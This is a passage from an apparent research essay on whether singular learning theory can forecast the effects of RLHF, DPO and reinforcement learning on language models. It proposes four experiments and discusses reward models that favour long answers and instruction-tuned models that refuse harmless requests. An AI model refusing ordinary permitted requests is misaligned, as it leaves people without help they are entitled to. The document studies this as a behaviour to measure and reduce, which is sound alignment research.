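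The theorem as it stands therefore does not cover RLHF, though an extension looks possible. For minima that are not global, Elliott and colleagues replace the condition on single episodes with a limit on the variance of the regret estimates relative to the average regret. The penalised objective seems to satisfy a similar limit near its optimum. In the same example with κ = 1, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an average regret of 0.005 and an average squared regret of 0.010. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 make both about four times as large, so their ratio hardly changes. If the model can represent π*, the LLC should also equal that of a supervised learner fitting samples from π*, because the two directions of the KL divergence agree to leading order near the optimum.

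An extended theorem would still not predict when RLHF switches between solutions, because the predicted time depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward and κ by 10 leaves π* and the LLC unchanged but makes the regret ten times as large. With an LLC gap of 20, increasing the regret gap from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the predicted switch from about 19,800 episodes to about 1,460. Supervised learning and DPO avoid this problem because their losses are negative log-probabilities, which have a fixed scale. In DPO, these are the log-probabilities of the human choices, so DPO would be a better test of the formula than RLHF.

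### How the small-data claim fares as a prediction

The small-data claim doesn't yet meet any of the four criteria. Researchers had observed these biases in reward models by 2020, years before Elliott and colleagues explained them. No result can contradict the claim until someone specifies the loss gap and the LLC gap, and nobody has tested it on a reward model. The data explanation has done better, since Bhalla and colleagues used it to forecast specific changes in a model's answers. SLT researchers could make their claim a forecast by measuring the two gaps and publishing the switching size before anyone trains the larger reward models.

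Patterning has a stronger record. Wang and colleagues tested it on a real reward model, and the reweighting could easily have failed to reduce the bias. However, they published the prediction together with its result, and patterning's advantage over SteerRM is small and comes from a different model. Susceptibilities also work for regular models, so patterning's success is not evidence that reward models favour long answers because the cue has a low LLC.

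## Experiments on language models that would decide the question

Researchers have already measured several effects of post-training (instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning) on language models. To be useful here, SLT would have to explain those effects better than existing accounts do, or predict something new.

### What post-training measurably changes

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked how many directions a model uses for its internal features. (This is a different Li from the one who studied emergent misalignment.) They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and recorded the activations at the last token. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, their measure is

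exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The value is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, and 1.18 when one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each.

In Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, the measure rose steadily during instruction tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better on competition maths than it had before reinforcement learning when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. This would happen if reinforcement learning made common solutions more common and eliminated rare ones. A solution with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 15 per cent chance of appearing within 16 attempts and a 92 per cent chance within 256, so losing it lowers the 256-attempt score much more.

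Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and they did not estimate LLCs. In a two-layer linear network, learning more features raises the LLC. One might therefore guess that the LLC, estimated on a fixed dataset, rises during instruction tuning and DPO and falls during reinforcement learning. This guess could easily be wrong, because their measure describes activations on web text, while the LLC describes how changes to the weights affect a loss. As a first forecast, it would take little compute, and it predicts only the direction of the change, which LLC estimates show more reliably than its size.

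Post-training also makes a model's answers less varied. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) cites a finding by Kirk and colleagues that RLHF improves performance on unfamiliar inputs but substantially reduces diversity. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete answers, and reports that instruction tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

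Some loss of diversity follows directly from the RLHF objective. Suppose a prompt has a very large number of equally likely answers, whose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. At the optimum, the effective number of answers (one divided by the chance that two samples match) shrinks to a fraction

exp(−s²/κ²)

of its original value, where κ is the strength of the KL penalty. That is 37 per cent when κ equals s and 1.8 per cent when κ is half of s. The LLC plays no part in this calculation.

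Tomihari gives another explanation, based on how one training step affects the model's other predictions. In Pythia-2.8B, the feature vectors for different texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 means the same direction. Making a rewarded token more likely in one context therefore tends to make it more likely elsewhere. Since the model mostly samples tokens it already favours, its confidence grows. The proof covers only one of two components of the update, and the argument about confidence applies to answers with a positive reward. Still, with two explanations available, predicting only that RLHF reduces diversity would provide little support for SLT.

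### Jumps in reward without a phase transition

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied when reinforcement learning succeeds by rewarding models for producing a particular line from a film. Qwen2-7B, which produced the line about 3.5 per cent of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5 per cent, never learned it. They argue that a model can learn even a behaviour it almost never produces at first if the reward gives partial credit for near misses.

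A model with two possible answers, only one of them rewarded, shows why progress can be so sudden. Let p be the probability of the rewarded answer. Gradient ascent on the expected reward, with a single adjustable weight, gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

p takes 34 units of time to reach one half if it starts at 3.5 per cent, and 210 units, about six times as long, if it starts at 0.5 per cent. In both cases, p stays close to its starting value for most of that time because the model rarely produces the answer it would learn from. A jump in reward is therefore no better evidence for a Bayesian phase transition than an S-shaped loss curve.

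### Work in progress at Timaeus and Resolution

In March 2026, Timaeus uploaded a reward model and an instruction-tuned model, both based on Pythia-70M, to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In July it uploaded a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The file name refers to a sentiment task and to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. In the same week, it uploaded two models with 410 million parameters whose file names also indicate reinforcement learning but do not identify a task. No paper about these runs appears to have been published by early December 2026, and there is no sign of a public forecast of their results.

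Several of the people behind this work, including Murfet and Hoogland from Timaeus, founded a larger nonprofit, Resolution, in 2026 with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. It plans to spend part of the money on small and medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs.

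Resolution's founders don't expect SLT to give a full account of post-training. In their launch announcement, they write that it might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene in training) but not the settings (what behaviour to aim for). Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026), a research agenda for post-training, relies mainly on the idea that models represent different personas. It mentions the LLC as a way to observe transitions during training but makes no forecast with it.

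The four experiments below would test SLT more directly. Their numbers are illustrative, and a forecast would need measured values instead.

### When a reward model stops relying on length

According to the free energy formula, a simple length cue should survive training on a small preference dataset and disappear with a larger one, provided that it makes the overall fit worse. Experimenters can ensure this by adding ties, as described in the previous section. The starting materials are already public. The cleanrl project has released a version of Pythia-1B instruction-tuned on Reddit summaries, and trl-lib, a collection of models and datasets, includes 179,000 comparisons of such summaries.

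The experimenters would first measure the gaps in loss and LLC between two reference reward models, one that uses length and one that ignores it. With the previous section's gaps of 0.005 in loss and 30 in LLC, the switch should come at about 66,600 comparisons. They should also check whether the length-based model keeps its solution when they continue training it on the final data. If it drifts smoothly into the other solution, the two are not in separate regions and the calculation does not apply.

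After publishing the forecast, researchers would train ten reward models at each of eight dataset sizes, from 10,000 to about 171,000, with each size 1.5 times the last. To measure how much each model relies on length, they would compare its scores for equally good summaries of different lengths. Every model should receive the same number of training steps, because larger datasets usually mean more steps.

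An ideal Bayesian learner's odds would shift from 100:1 in favour of the length cue to 100:1 against it within about 2,000 comparisons. SGD may make the shift less sharp, but most of the decline in length bias should still occur between two neighbouring dataset sizes. A slow decline across the whole range would count against the theory, as would a sharp decline at the wrong size. If the bias levelled off above zero, the explanation based on the data would look better.

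The scale of the LLC estimates is the weak point. If the true LLC gap could be half or twice the estimate, the predicted switch could fall anywhere between 31,000 and 142,000 comparisons, which covers most of the experiment. One remedy is to calibrate the estimates on another cue, such as exclamation marks, and then forecast the result for length.

The experiment should compare the LLC forecast with one that uses the Hessian trace instead, and with a simple extrapolation from the reward models trained on the smallest datasets. Showing that the switch moves when the loss gap changes would not be enough to support the LLC forecast. If the gap doubled to 0.01, the free energy formula predicts that the switch would move from 66,600 to about 31,000. But if the length cue had a fixed advantage unrelated to the LLC, perhaps because it lies closer to the pretrained weights, the switch would move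 to 33,300, which ten runs per size could hardly distinguish from 31,000.

### Whether the LLC rises when reward jumps

In their gridworld, Elliott and colleagues found that the LLC spiked when the agent's regret dropped. If the same pattern holds in a language model, the LLC should rise when the reward jumps. They also give a reason to expect the LLC to do better than the Hessian trace. During the final phase of ten runs, the LLC had an average rank correlation of −0.99 with training time, compared with −0.49 for the trace. However, the LLC's steadier decline does not necessarily make it a more accurate measure of complexity.

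Pythia-410M is a better choice for this test than the smallest Pythia models. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning on children's stories raised Pythia-410M's reward by 1.355 but changed Pythia-70M's by only −0.075. The task also matters, because Pythia-410M got worse on Wikipedia text. Reward for positive or negative sentiment may also rise smoothly, with no jump to study. A jump is more likely with a task like the film quote, in which the rewarded answer is rare but not too rare.

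The experimenters could estimate the LLC without generating new answers at every sampled setting of the model's weights. They would sample answers from the starting model once, weight each by exp(r/κ), and use the weighted average of −log p(y | x, w) as the loss. This approximates supervised learning from the best distribution under the RLHF objective and needs only forward passes. The approximation gets worse quickly as the KL penalty weakens, because a few high-reward answers dominate the average. By the formula given earlier for diversity, 100,000 answers are equivalent to about 37,000 equally weighted answers when κ equals s, 1,800 when κ is half of s, and 12 when κ is a third of s.

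The number of pretrained models matters more than the number of runs. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), GRPO runs from the same pretrained model nearly coincided even with different random seeds, and the real differences were between pretrained models. If results from the same pretrained model have a correlation of 0.9, four runs from each of five models provide only about as much information as 5.4 independent runs. With 24 runs, it would be better to do two from each of 12 models.

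The experimenters should define a jump before looking at any LLCs, for example as the tenth of the run with the largest gain in reward. For each pretrained model, they would check whether the LLC's steepest rise, averaged over both runs, falls within that tenth. If the timing of the two were unrelated, five or more of the 12 models would match only about once in 230 experiments. Fewer than five matches would count against the prediction, and so would a clear pattern of the LLC falling during jumps.

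Even 12 matches would leave a simple alternative, because the KL distance between the model and its starting point will probably also rise sharply when the reward jumps. The LLC would add something only if it rose before both the KL distance and the reward, so that a developer could use it as a warning. The experimenters could also repeat the runs with partial credit for near misses, which should remove the plateau. If the LLC still rose by a similar amount, it would be responding to what the model had learned and not just to the suddenness of the change.

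### Which instruction examples cause a behaviour

The third test uses susceptibilities to find the training examples responsible for an unwanted behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests. The experimenters would fine-tune Pythia-1B on 10,000 instruction examples until the loss levelled off. They would then use SGLD to measure the covariance between the loss on a set of unnecessary refusals and the loss on each training example. The examples with the strongest positive covariance should encourage the behaviour most.

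To check this, researchers would retrain from the pretrained model without the 500 highest-ranked examples. For comparison, they would also retrain with no examples removed, without 500 random examples, without 500 found by searching the text for refusals, and without 500 chosen with classical influence functions (EK-FAC). Ten runs for each of these five groups, plus ten for a special group described below, make 60 runs.

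This many runs can detect a fairly small effect. Suppose the refusal rate varies by about 3 percentage points between random seeds, and each model answers 1,000 test prompts. The standard error of the difference between two groups is about 1.5 points, so the experiment would usually detect a true difference of 4 points. The gridworld experiment needed about 100 runs per group because each run produced only a yes-or-no result.

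Susceptibilities fail this test if removing the examples selected with them changes the refusal rate no more than removing random ones. If they only do as well as the text search, they work but are not worth the extra computation. A tie with EK-FAC would support the method but not the theory of singularities, because susceptibilities and EK-FAC agree to leading order in a regular model.

To address this problem, the experimenters would remove from the sixth group 500 examples that susceptibilities rank highly and EK-FAC does not. If this changed the habit much more than removing random examples, susceptibilities would have identified influential examples that the classical approximation missed. The cause might still be an ordinary error in EK-FAC rather than a singularity, so it would be useful to also test a small model for which researchers can calculate the full Hessian.

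### Which of two equally accurate models learned the intended rule

Murfet originally argued that many different solutions can pass the same safety tests. The fourth test therefore compares pairs of instruction-tuned models that do equally well on ordinary test questions but have learned different rules. For example, one model might have learned to recognise danger and the other to react to particular words.

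The intended rule could be either the simpler or the more complex of the two, so the forecasters have to commit to whether a higher or lower LLC indicates it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect intended behaviour to be more complex, which suggests choosing the model with the higher LLC in each pair. A separate team would construct 40 pairs, each for a different task, and withhold the prompts that reveal which model learned which rule. Random guessing would get 27 or more pairs right about 2 per cent of the time.

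A score near 20 would mean that the LLC does not help with this problem. A score far below 20 would suggest that the intended rules are usually simpler, the opposite of the forecast. The experiment should also score the Hessian trace and the KL distance from the pretrained model on the same choices, and the LLC has to beat both.

Direct evaluation is a harder baseline to beat. If a developer knows which prompts separate the two rules, testing the model on a few of them will almost always show which rule it follows. The LLC is valuable only if it works when nobody has thought of those prompts, so the forecasters must not see them. Without this restriction, a sceptic could repeat Greenblatt's complaint that testing the model would have given the same answer.

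*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that researchers could use for a smaller version of this test. The models differ only in the last stretch of pretraining, which included safety-related text for one of them. After the same instruction tuning they were nearly alike, but later DPO or reinforcement learning affected them differently. In a check on Pythia-1B, the two models refused harmless requests at almost the same rate (37.8 and 37.7 per cent), but the one with the safety text lost less of its ability to refuse harmful ones. The models did not match exactly before DPO, so the comparison would need to correct for their starting scores. An SLT researcher could estimate both models' LLCs before DPO and use them to forecast which model would keep its refusals.

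Estan Ruiz, in *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, proposes a related project in which students would fine-tune models with different safety methods, track the LLC during training, and test whether how it changes is related to how easily users can get around the model's refusals. Ruiz does not predict what the relation would be, so almost any pattern could look like a finding.

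### Cost and settings

Most of these experiments are small. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If each comparison contains 1,000 tokens and each of the 80 reward models in the first test trains for as many steps as one pass through the largest dataset, together they would need about 57 hours on one GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The third test has 60 fine-tuning runs, plus sampling that takes as much compute as about 100 more. It would need about 10 hours on the same GPU if each example has 500 tokens and each run makes three passes through the data. Reinforcement learning takes longer because the model has to write its answers. Timaeus reports that sampling needs more memory than training, but that standard ways of splitting a model across several chips keep this manageable. An organisation with Resolution's budget could afford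 all four tests many times over.

The sampler settings are a bigger threat to a fair result than the cost. If researchers try five values each for the temperature, the localisation strength and the step size, they have 125 combinations. If each had a 5 per cent chance of showing a spurious effect, about six would show one. The experimenters should choose the settings on separate models, publish them with the code, and use them unchanged. They should also announce a second temperature in advance and report the results at both, because a conclusion that holds at only one temperature is fragile.

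Other researchers already work this way. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) pre-registered its comparison of GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a theory unrelated to SLT, about fine-tuning a model to prefer the correct word over a near-synonym, passed a blind test. The theory predicted the critical learning rate for a new architecture to within 2.1 per cent of the value found afterwards. The result applies to a narrow problem, a limit stated in the paper, but SLT has no comparable forecast for a fine-tuned language model.

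### How each side could explain away the results

Both sides will have room for excuses unless they agree on the rules before the experiments begin.

| Test | A supporter's excuse for failure | A sceptic's dismissal of success | What to agree in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length cue | The LLC estimates had the wrong scale | More data always weakens a false cue | The permitted error, and how sharp the decline must be |
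| Jumps in reward | The model was too far from a minimum for a valid LLC | Any measure of change would have jumped | The definition of a jump, and how much earlier the LLC must rise |
| Instruction examples | Removing 500 examples was too large a change for a linear approximation | Influence functions or a text search would have found them | The number removed, and the margin over each rival |
| Equally accurate models | The intended rule happened to be simpler in these tasks | A few well-chosen prompts would have been enough | The direction of the forecast, and who may see the prompts |

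Some of these excuses could be true, and the bracket experiment may well have changed its data too much for a linear approximation. But an excuse like this implies a prediction that can be tested. If removing 500 examples is too many, removing 100 should work better, and the supporter can publish that prediction before the next set of runs. A sceptic's claim that a simpler measure would have done as well can also be tested, because the experimenters will have saved the checkpoints and anyone can try the simpler measure on them.
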